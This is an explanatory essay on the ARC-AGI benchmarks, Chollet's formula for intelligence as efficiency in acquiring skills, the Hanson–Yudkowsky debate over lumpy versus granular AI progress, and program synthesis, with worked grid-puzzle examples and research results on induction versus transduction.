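# Program synthesis, the ARC benchmarks and the claim that AI lacks an ingredient

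## The dispute and the three ARC tests

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019 with a paper arguing that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any one task is poor evidence of it. He has since argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack something that this kind of learning needs. A missing ingredient, in this sense, is a capability or method that current AI lacks and that larger models and more data would not supply. He sees program synthesis as part of the remedy. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that reproduces a few given examples, then runs it on new inputs.

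Chollet built the tests to expose the gap, which the first did for about five years and the newest for less than six months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), listed four frontier models (the most capable models of the day), all of which scored below 1%, with the best at 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations and passes on its actions. The harness that produced the lower score carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

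This rise in scores is odd for a test of something AI supposedly lacked. Someone may have added the ingredient between March and September, the models may have had it already while the test conditions hid it, or the scores may have risen for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. Each time it predicts the next fragment of a word, they adjust the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. The model can eventually continue a story, answer a question or write a program, because the training text included all of these. In ordinary use the weights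 stay fixed, and whatever the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation.

The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* use "base" for a model that answers in one pass, without extended reasoning. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before answering, which lets it try ideas, check them and drop them. Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by whether code passes its tests or a sum is right), and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes a model towards getting results, at least where somebody can check them, whereas pretraining pushes it towards resembling its data.

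The difference shows up on Chollet's tests. From 2019 to 2024, models improved mainly through more pretraining, but base models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. They still did poorly on it in March 2026, as *ARC-AGI-3* reports. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first language models to make a real breakthrough on the test, in late 2024.

### From grid puzzles to games

Each task in the first two versions gives the solver a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input for which it must produce the output. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with two-by-two grids. In the first pair, the input has only one coloured cell, colour 1 at the top left, and the output is filled with colour 1. The second pair follows the same pattern with a cell of colour 4 at the bottom left, and the third with a cell of colour 6. The new input has one cell of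 colour 8, at the bottom right, so the correct output is a grid filled with colour 8.

This small example shows what makes the tasks difficult. Colour 8 appears in none of the pairs, so a solver cannot look the answer up. The pairs also fit more than one rule. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" fits them but fails on the new input, where the left column is empty. Each real task has its own rule and uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

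The rules draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, basic concepts such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals, which people have at birth or acquire very early. The designers left out language and cultural symbols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a task in written English would handicap any system or person that knows little English. The designers want to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than the use of stored knowledge.

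The three versions differ as follows:

- **ARC-AGI-1** (2019) is the original collection of grid puzzles. A person needs about 30 seconds for a task.
- **ARC-AGI-2** (March 2025) keeps the format and demands longer reasoning, with several rules to apply in sequence or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. A task takes a person about 300 seconds.
- **ARC-AGI-3** (March 2026) replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

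ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100% on the games. According to the technical report, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% score therefore means that people can solve every game, though a given person may well fail some of them.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

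A score on any of these tests means little without the name of the set it comes from. Anyone can download the public set and train a system on it. The Foundation shows the semi-private set only to the models it tests, through the companies' own interfaces. The companies agree not to keep the data, but the tasks pass through their computers, and ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time. The private set stays offline and is used for the prize competition, in which entrants submit code that runs without internet access. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks, 1,000 of them for training, and 120 in each of the two hidden sets. ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games hidden, with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

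A system's score can fall by more than half depending on which set of tasks it is tested on. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports how several existing systems scored on both the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and a new semi-private set. The winner of the 2020 competition, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 9% to 5%. Such gaps arise partly because the public tasks are easier. They may also arise because developers could see the public tasks while they worked, or because models had those tasks in their training data, but the scores alone are not enough to separate these causes. A system by Ryan Greenblatt scored about the same on both sets, with 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

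The Foundation's documents conflict on which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but in the testing policy, whose current text postdates the Astra results, the Foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Until the Foundation resolves this conflict, a public score on the games shouldn't be read as a floor or a ceiling for the semi-private score.

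Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still generate millions of imitation tasks and train on those. This is one form of benchmark targeting, which means preparing a system for a known test. *ARC-AGI-3* says the Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Lumpy and granular progress

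How much a missing ingredient matters depends on who is right in an older argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The argument goes back at least to a 1998 mailing-list message by Hanson, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply. Hanson wrote that if AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would all fit on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was very far from true, and concluded that lots of little insights mattered, the kind that take years of reading and experience to collect. The two debated this at length on Hanson's blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011.

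Progress is lumpy, in Hanson's word, if most of it comes from a few large innovations, and granular if most of it comes from many small ones. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of their 2011 debate, Hanson wrote that they disagreed about how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If they are very powerful, a research team that finds one could build an AI that looks for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together. The AI would rebuild itself around each new insight, and within weeks it might know more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this quite unlikely, mainly because the economic literature on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, and that the big recent ones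 owed more to combining many small contributions than to new designs.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as the model. He argued that people who had such insights into intelligence might gain sudden advantages over people who lacked them. He also pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because they could accumulate discoveries through culture, which doesn't require great novelty in the brain's design.

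Neither man's evidence settles the dispute. The literature Hanson relied on concerns innovation in general, and AI could be an exception. Yudkowsky's best case is a single event, which he himself called a sample of one, and it came about through natural selection rather than research. They still disagreed after later results. After DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a rather simple system, which Hanson's view made unlikely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson granted that AlphaGo, the earlier program in the same line, was a lump but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also noted that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that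 this pattern is similar in every academic field. This is weaker support than it seems, because a pattern that is the same everywhere may reflect how academics cite and reveal little about the size of the advances. Hanson partly allowed for this possibility.

Lumpiness determines how much warning people get. In the same interview, Hanson supposed that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on many small steps, it will take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%, and observers can see roughly how far along they are.

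It also matters whether a project that finds a large insight keeps it to itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes two extremes. In one, the first AI to improve itself explosively owes its lead to a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. In the other, AIs trade improvements freely and nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky expected something closer to the first, but he had come to take the second more seriously because chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code.

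If Chollet is right that a single missing idea separates today's systems from general AI, whoever finds it could abruptly make a limited system far more capable, and benchmark results from the month before might give little sign of the jump. If general AI instead requires many small gains, capabilities should rise more smoothly and progress should be visible earlier.

But a missing ingredient need not arrive suddenly, because developers could add it piecemeal, starting with weak versions. Hanson similarly observed that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which smooths out their effect. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the ability to reason at length before answering as the key innovation behind language models' first real progress on Chollet's tests, and that ability developed in stages. It began in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets an existing model to write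 out its steps. OpenAI developed the idea internally and then sold it as o1, two years after the first experiments.

The inference also fails in the other direction, since small steps can add up to an abrupt change. Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Layer 57 was much like layer 56, but once it was in place, each splitting atom could set off an average of 1.0006 further splits, enough for the reaction to sustain itself.

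## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's claim that AI lacks an ingredient depends on what he means by intelligence. AI researchers have usually judged machines by how well they perform a task, such as chess, image recognition or a video game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explained why he rejected this approach and gave a formula for measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills.

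### How developers can buy skill

In the 1970s many researchers assumed that a program would need general abilities such as planning and learning to master chess, because people use them when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without these general abilities, by searching through possible moves using rules that its programmers had written. Neither the machine nor what its builders learned was useful beyond similar board games. Chollet accepted that skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that also works elsewhere, whereas a machine may have reached the same strength in another way.

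Chollet described two such ways. A developer can build in prior knowledge, or priors, as when a programmer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program. The intelligence is then the programmer's, and the program has none. A developer can also add training data. Chollet's example is a table that pairs situations with good responses. Given a new situation, it returns the response to the most similar stored one. With enough data, the table could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling anything different. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

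Chollet ranked systems by how much a new situation can differ from earlier ones before they fail. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position doesn't generalise at all, since nothing in the game is uncertain. An image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally when it sorts new ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the builders didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet knew of no example outside biology. In 2019 he put deep learning, the training of large neural networks, at the local level.

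A situation can be new to a program but familiar to the person who wrote it. Chollet therefore counted a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers had met it before. He called success in such situations developer-aware generalisation and wanted a test to measure it.

### The formula

Put informally, Chollet's measure is how much new skill a learner gets out of its priors and experience. To make it exact, he separated the learner from what it produces. An intelligent system goes through a training phase on a task and outputs a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations without further help. On an ARC puzzle, the system might be an engine that studies the example grids and writes a program, and the skill program would be the code that converts the next grid. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the system that made it. In slightly simplified notation,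 the intelligence of a system is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers the tasks in the scope, which are all the tasks that the evaluator values and the system can learn. Chollet thought it made no sense to speak of intelligence without a scope. The task value ω is a weight that the evaluator chooses, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. A curriculum is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and p is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

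The other three terms are amounts of information, which Chollet defined using algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r as input. Programs are strings too, so the same measure shows how much of one program is already contained in another. Below, S is the shortest program that solves the task, and A is the system before it trains on the task.

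Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with:

P = [ H(S) − H(S | A) ] / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that knows a great deal about other subjects pays almost nothing for it.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and T, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations:

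GD = H(S | A, T) / H(S)

(Chollet describes this as the share that they explain, but his formula gives the remainder.) He illustrated the idea with labelled points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. A task is difficult in this sense if the simplest rule that fits past examples needs a lot of rewriting before it works on future ones.

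Experience is the relevant new information that training offers, added up step by step:

E = Σ [ H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ) ] / H(S)

Here Aₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred steps of the same material, the fast learner's experience stops growing after step ten, while the slow learner's keeps growing until step one hundred. Priors and generalisation difficulty lie between 0 and 1, but experience can exceed 1 because information that a learner fails to absorb is counted again when it reappears.

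A toy case shows how the ratio favours learners that need less experience. With one task and ω, θ and p set to 1, only the fraction remains. Two learners reach the same skill, both with priors of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. The first uses experience of 0.2 and scores 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2. The second uses experience of 7.8, nearly eight times the information in the solution, and scores 0.8 / (0.2 + 7.8) = 0.1. The two would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but on Chollet's measure the first scores twenty times as high.

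Prior knowledge lowers the score by increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator, because whatever the system already has no longer counts as missing. Apart from a small constant, GD cannot exceed 1 − P. A system that starts with the complete solution has a P of 1 and a GD of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

### Core knowledge and the design of ARC

Chollet set conditions for comparing two systems. They need the same scope, the same target level of skill and similar priors, and the more intelligent one is then whichever needs less experience. He thought it impractical to measure priors fully, so he proposed a test that assumes only core knowledge and lists it explicitly:

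- **Objects.** People expect things to hold together, to go on existing and to affect one another by contact. In ARC, a solver may have to pick out a shape by its colour, recover it from under noise, or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle.
- **Agents and goals.** People see some objects as pursuing aims. ARC grids have no time dimension, but a solver can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process. Chollet thought this prior useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
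- **Numbers.** Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and sorted. Those in ARC stay below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** This includes lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

Chollet excluded learned symbols, even ones as familiar as arrows. To hold experience constant, he limited each task to a few example pairs, 3.3 on average. He made most tasks by hand, because a developer who worked out the rules of an automatic generator could solve everything it produced. Of the 1,000 tasks in the 2019 collection, 200 were private. Three people with high IQs tried the tasks separately, and at least one solved each task.

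These controls work only if developers respect them. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Read strictly, that rule excludes every language model. His control on experience also proved weaker than he had hoped. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that one of the leading approaches relied on pretraining on millions of generated ARC tasks, and that with enough scale "you can always cheat".

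### Four meanings of efficiency

People who argue about whether a system solved ARC efficiently may be counting different things.

| Kind of efficiency | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | The data or examples a learner needs to reach a given skill |
| Compute efficiency | The calculations a system performs, in training or while answering |
| Cost per task | The money someone pays for each task |
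| Action efficiency | The moves a system makes in an environment, including exploratory ones |

Chollet's experience term is closest to sample efficiency, although it measures relevant information rather than the number of examples. He left computation, time, energy and risk out of the formula and listed them as alternatives that others might add. In *On a measure of intelligence*, however, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) counted lower compute use as one mark of an efficient learner, and ARC Prize summarizes the definition as how quickly one can learn new skills, which suggests that time matters too.

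A system can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. A program that tests a million candidate rules against three example grids uses very little data but a lot of computation. If the company that runs a model cuts its price, the cost per task falls but the computation stays the same. A player that thinks for an hour before each move may use fewer actions but do worse on every other measure. This matters for ARC-AGI-3, which compares a player's action count with people's. A programmer's blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, makes a similar point about OpenAI Five. Running many games at once on a large cluster can get through 45,000 years of play in a short time, but the system learned extremely slowly when measured in playing time.

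The gap between people and language models is widest in sample efficiency. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on amounts of text a child might plausibly encounter, cites earlier researchers who considered the quantity of data the models' most egregious advantage over people. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel said Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is 150,000 times the 100 million tokens that Kotar and Tuckute treat as developmental scale in *Model Connectomes* (2025). But a trained model facing an ARC puzzle sees the same few examples as a person, so the size of the gap depends on whether the model's earlier training data is counted.

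### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate the formula, because it uses algorithmic complexity, which is uncomputable. No program can find, for every string, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value. He also shows that generalisation difficulty depends on the programming language used to measure length. Suppose the two complexities in the ratio are 1 and 100 in one language, which gives a difficulty of 0.01 and makes the task very easy. In a language that adds a million to both, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, which is almost 1 and makes the same task nearly as hard as possible.

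One reply, which Gurevich accepts in principle, is to fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible. This settles the choice of language, but the lengths remain uncomputable. Chollet suggested using computable approximations, and researchers have since proposed some for generalisation difficulty. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) estimates how much a system's internal model must change to cope with something new, using practical description lengths in place of the shortest possible ones. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) measures how much information a learner's built-in assumptions must supply on top of the training data. Neither yields the full ratio, which also needs priors and experience. Gurevich concluded that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on the mathematics, which can serve as motivation, as it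 usually does elsewhere. On that reading, the formula identifies what should raise or lower a score but provides no way to assign one.

An ARC score is the share of tasks a system solves, which isn't an estimate of the ratio either. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he hadn't quantified how much generalisation the tasks require. If all test-takers had the same priors and experience, the share solved would rank them by efficiency, because the denominator would be equal for everyone. When developers prepare their systems to different degrees, a higher score no longer implies greater efficiency. Chollet suggested a more direct test, in which the solver asks for new inputs, gets feedback on each answer, and is scored on how much feedback it needed before it became reliable. The first two versions of ARC don't work this way, though the third comes closer by counting actions.

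It is also unclear what success on the puzzles predicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet's evidence that it measures something wider was that people's scores on similar IQ tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But he rejected the same inference for chess, and a correlation among people may not hold for machines that solve the puzzles differently. He called his own claims highly speculative and compared them with the earlier hopes for chess. He also listed the lack of evidence that ARC scores predict anything else as one of the test's main weaknesses.

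Other critics object that the definition departs from what people mean by intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also asks whether a student who learns fast but slows down at 90% of the material is more intelligent than one who starts slowly but overtakes the first from there. Chollet's framework can answer this second question because it compares learners at a fixed level of skill, although the answer depends on the level the evaluator picks. It doesn't resolve the objection about children. Chollet says he wanted a useful guide for research and never claimed to have the one true definition. Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his view, and Valiant thought this defence was incomplete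 because whoever proposes a model should state what real-world phenomenon it describes.

The choice of priors may also favour people. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* remarks that two-dimensional grids suit human eyes and that a plain list would be a more natural object for general reasoning. Patel raised a related objection in 2024, that language models received ARC grids as strings of digits, which people would struggle with too. Chollet replied that the grids are small, use only ten symbols and are easy to write out as sequences. He argued that reading the grid isn't the obstacle, because a language model trained further on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them. That shows a model can learn to read grids, but not that it reads unfamiliar ones as easily as a person sees them.

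Chollet answered the broader complaint that his measure is human-centred by arguing that any measure must have a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope anyone can yet assess. He considers human intelligence specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route, although the two problems look much alike. This is a reasonable defence of measuring human-like intelligence, but it also means that a low ARC score shows only that a system learns poorly on tasks that suit human priors, not that it learns poorly in general.

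### How to count pretraining

A language model's score depends most on how one counts pretraining. The slow learner in the toy case had priors of 0.2, experience of 7.8 and a score of 0.1. Suppose it is a neural network, and 7.6 of its experience came from pretraining, before it saw the first puzzle. If the count starts after pretraining, experience falls to 0.2, and whatever the network retained from pretraining moves into priors, which can't exceed 1. If priors rise to 0.6, the difficulty is at most 0.4, and the score can reach 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5, five times the original score, even though the network and its answers are the same.

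Those who would start the count after pretraining compare pretraining with what people receive from evolution. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, told Patel in 2025 that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. Patel replied that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to supply a method of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the genome must be a drastic compression, but argued that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the machinery that lets a model pick up patterns from the text in front of it. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the machinery.

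Others compare pretraining with growing up. In the 2024 interview, Patel argued that people spend years on drills in algebra and geometry before they can do calculus, and that models should be allowed practice too. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs building blocks from memory and that school learning is mostly memorisation, but he denied that people are limited to memorisation. He said they are born with very little knowledge and can adapt to situations that nothing has prepared them for.

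Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected both comparisons when he spoke to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said pretraining is meant to play the part of both childhood and evolution but has no real human counterpart. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply. Sutskever also argued that evolution can't explain the whole difference. People learn mathematics and programming well, though neither existed for nearly all of human history, so people probably have a better way of learning rather than a complicated inherited prior. This argument is weaker for ARC, because its puzzles are visual and Sutskever allowed that evolution may have given people a great deal for vision.

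Language researchers have met the same problem. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) notes that people can't learn from more sentences than they meet in a lifetime, and that models trained on more fail as theories of the brain. It rejects the reply that pretraining plays the role of evolution, because the language ability people inherit isn't specific to any one language. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) finds the comparison weak whether pretraining is likened to evolution or to infancy. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), language models also have biases that come from selection by their engineers, in addition to what they get from the training text.

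Kotar and Tuckute built the two stages separately. An outer loop, representing evolution, produced a structure that a new language model inherited before learning from 100 million tokens. The model did as well as or better than two closely matched models on language tasks and on similarity to human behaviour and brain data. An inherited starting point can therefore help when data are scarce. In ordinary language models, though, a single training procedure covers both stages, and there is no agreed way to divide it between them.

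In the basic setup of Chollet's 2019 paper, a system begins each task with only its built-in priors. A finished language model begins with its trained weights, so by that rule pretraining belongs under priors. Since only relevant information counts, having read novels would barely count against a model, while having practised on a million imitation puzzles would count heavily against it. This fits Chollet's 2024 remark to Patel that he would like to see a language model reach 80% on ARC without training that tried to anticipate the test. This is probably the fairest way to count, but it makes the verdict depend on what was in the training data, which companies seldom disclose in full.

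Chollet distinguished inherited knowledge, which a test should control for, from inherited strategies for learning, which he considered intelligence itself, but his formula puts both into P. If Karpathy is right that pretraining supplies both, the formula penalizes a language model partly for what Chollet wants to measure. Some developers later avoided much of this dispute by training small models on ARC tasks without any pretraining.

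## Program synthesis: learning a rule by searching for a program

A neural network normally needs many examples because each training step changes its weights only slightly. Program synthesis can work from the three or so examples in an ARC puzzle because the computer tests complete rules against them. The search takes a lot of computation, though, because there are usually far too many programs to try them all.

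### A worked example

Fitzgerald (2020), in the programming tutorial *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, defines program synthesis more broadly, as automatically finding a program that implements a given specification. That would cover a coding assistant that writes software on request. But the assistant's user describes the software in words and wants the program itself, whereas the only specification in an ARC puzzle is the example pairs, and the program is a guess at an unstated rule. The two activities overlap, because a language model can propose candidate programs for an ARC puzzle, and researchers disagree about whether a reasoning model's written steps also count as a program.

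The search needs a language to write programs in. Many ARC solvers use a domain-specific language, a set of basic operations, or primitives, that suits one kind of problem. A toy version might have four:

- **mirror** swaps left and right.
- **flip** swaps top and bottom.
- **turn** rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise.
- **drop** lets every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column.

Here is a small task, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

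```
Example 1          Example 2          New input
1 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     5 0 0
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     2 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 5 0
0 0 0    0 0 1     0 0 0    0 0 2     0 0 0
```

The simplest search tries the shortest programs first. All four one-step programs fail on Example 1, since "mirror" and "turn" leave the coloured cell at the top right and "flip" and "drop" leave it at the bottom left. Of the 16 two-step programs, eight reproduce Example 1, and Example 2 eliminates six of those. Some of the candidates fare as follows:

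| Program | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | Fails: cell at top right | Not tried |
| turn, turn | Fits | Fails: cell at middle right |
| mirror, flip | Fits | Fails: cell at middle right |
| turn, drop | Fits | Fails: cell at bottom centre |
| mirror, drop | Fits | Fits |

The other remaining program, "drop, mirror", always gives the same result. Both programs turn the new input into a grid that is empty except for its bottom row, 0 5 5. The computer solved this puzzle without training on any others, but only because somebody had chosen suitable primitives, which count as priors in Chollet's formula.

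### Too many programs

Real ARC tasks need many more than four primitives. With 100 primitives, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs five steps long. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need almost three hours to try them all, and about three million years to try all the programs ten steps long. Fitzgerald notes that researchers have found cleverer ways to rule out whole groups of programs at once, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length.

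Suppose instead that a guide uses the puzzle to narrow the choice to five plausible primitives at each step. That leaves 5⁵, or 3,125, five-step programs. There are fewer than ten million ten-step programs, which the same computer could test in ten seconds. But the guide may throw out a primitive that the solution needs. If it keeps the right one 90% of the time at each step, a five-step solution remains in the search only about 59% of the time.

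Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, considered unguided search a poor model of intelligence even where it works. In their joint talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), he pointed out that a person doing a puzzle sees a couple of possible solutions and checks those rather than testing millions. He estimated that beating the first version of ARC by sampling programs from a language model would take more than 100 million attempts per task. A large data centre could do that, but he didn't think the result would be general intelligence.

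### Why a short program should generalise

Many programs can fit the same examples, so a synthesiser needs some basis for choosing one over another. For example, a program could store the two example inputs with their outputs and return a blank grid for anything else. It would fit the examples as well as "mirror, drop" does, but it would be useless on the new input.

Someone could write such a table for any outputs, so its fit is no evidence that it has captured the rule. But there are too few short programs to fit every possible set of outputs. The toy language has only 20 programs of one or two steps, while a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten symbols in a billion ways, and two such grids in 10¹⁸ ways. If both output grids were filled at random, the chance that any of the 20 programs would reproduce them is at most 20 in 10¹⁸. A short program that fits is therefore very unlikely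 to fit by luck.

The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing programs. It favours the program with the smallest value of

L(program) + L(data | program)

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of whatever corrections it needs to reproduce the data exactly. The stored table has no errors but a large first term. A program that always outputs a blank grid is very short but needs correcting. When several programs fit perfectly, the second term is zero for all of them and the shortest wins.

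The counting argument rules out luck, but it can't rule out a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on the examples. Suppose the toy language had a fifth primitive, "corner", which clears the grid and puts one cell of its colour at the bottom right. This fits both examples in a single step, so the principle now selects it over "mirror, drop". On the new input, "corner" gives 0 0 5 in the bottom row, but the intended answer is 0 5 5. The puzzle is the same, but what counts as short depends on the language, as in Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula. The principle therefore works well only if the primitives suit the problems. A third example with two coloured cells would also have ruled out "corner".

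*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 9% of the programs that fitted an ARC task's examples gave a wrong answer on the test input. The paper's system sampled programs from a neural network rather than picking the shortest, so the figure doesn't measure how well minimum description length works. About half of these errors came from tasks on which most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have avoided them.

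### Writing the rule or predicting the answer

Li and colleagues compared two ways of solving a puzzle. In induction, the solver writes a rule that explains the examples and then runs it, as in the toy search. In transduction, it predicts the output grid directly from the examples and the new input, without stating a rule. With induction, the solver can check a rule against the examples, but it may not find one. Transduction always gives an answer, but the solver can't check it in the same way.

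To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained both kinds of solver from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on the same puzzles. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solved one ARC training task and could generate new inputs for it. A language model then varied and recombined these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles. One copy of Llama learned to write the Python program for a puzzle, and the other learned to output the answer grid. They tested both on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two tries per task.

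The induction model solved about 19% of the tasks, after sampling 2,048 programs for each, and the transduction model solved about 15%. Using transduction only when no program fitted the examples raised the score to 26.5%. In an earlier run with lower-quality training puzzles, one model failed most of the tasks that the other solved. Chance in training doesn't explain this difference, because models of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks even when their training started from different random settings. Induction did better at counting, exact computation and rules that combine several concepts. Transduction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

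With 400,000 puzzles and 20,000 sampled programs per task, induction reached 38%. Transduction reached 43% once the researchers briefly retrained the model on each new task and compared its predictions across altered versions of the puzzle. Together, the two scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% on the same tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's contest, the best systems using only one approach scored around 40%, and all the top entries used both.

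These results support Chollet's view that explicit programs add something to direct prediction. But a neural network wrote the programs, so the experiment didn't compare symbolic AI with neural networks. The researchers also say that, in theory, the two models should converge with unlimited training data, so their different strengths may partly reflect limited training. Induction also depended heavily on computation. When the team reduced its system to fit the contest's limits, induction solved only 4% of the private tasks, compared with 18% for transduction.

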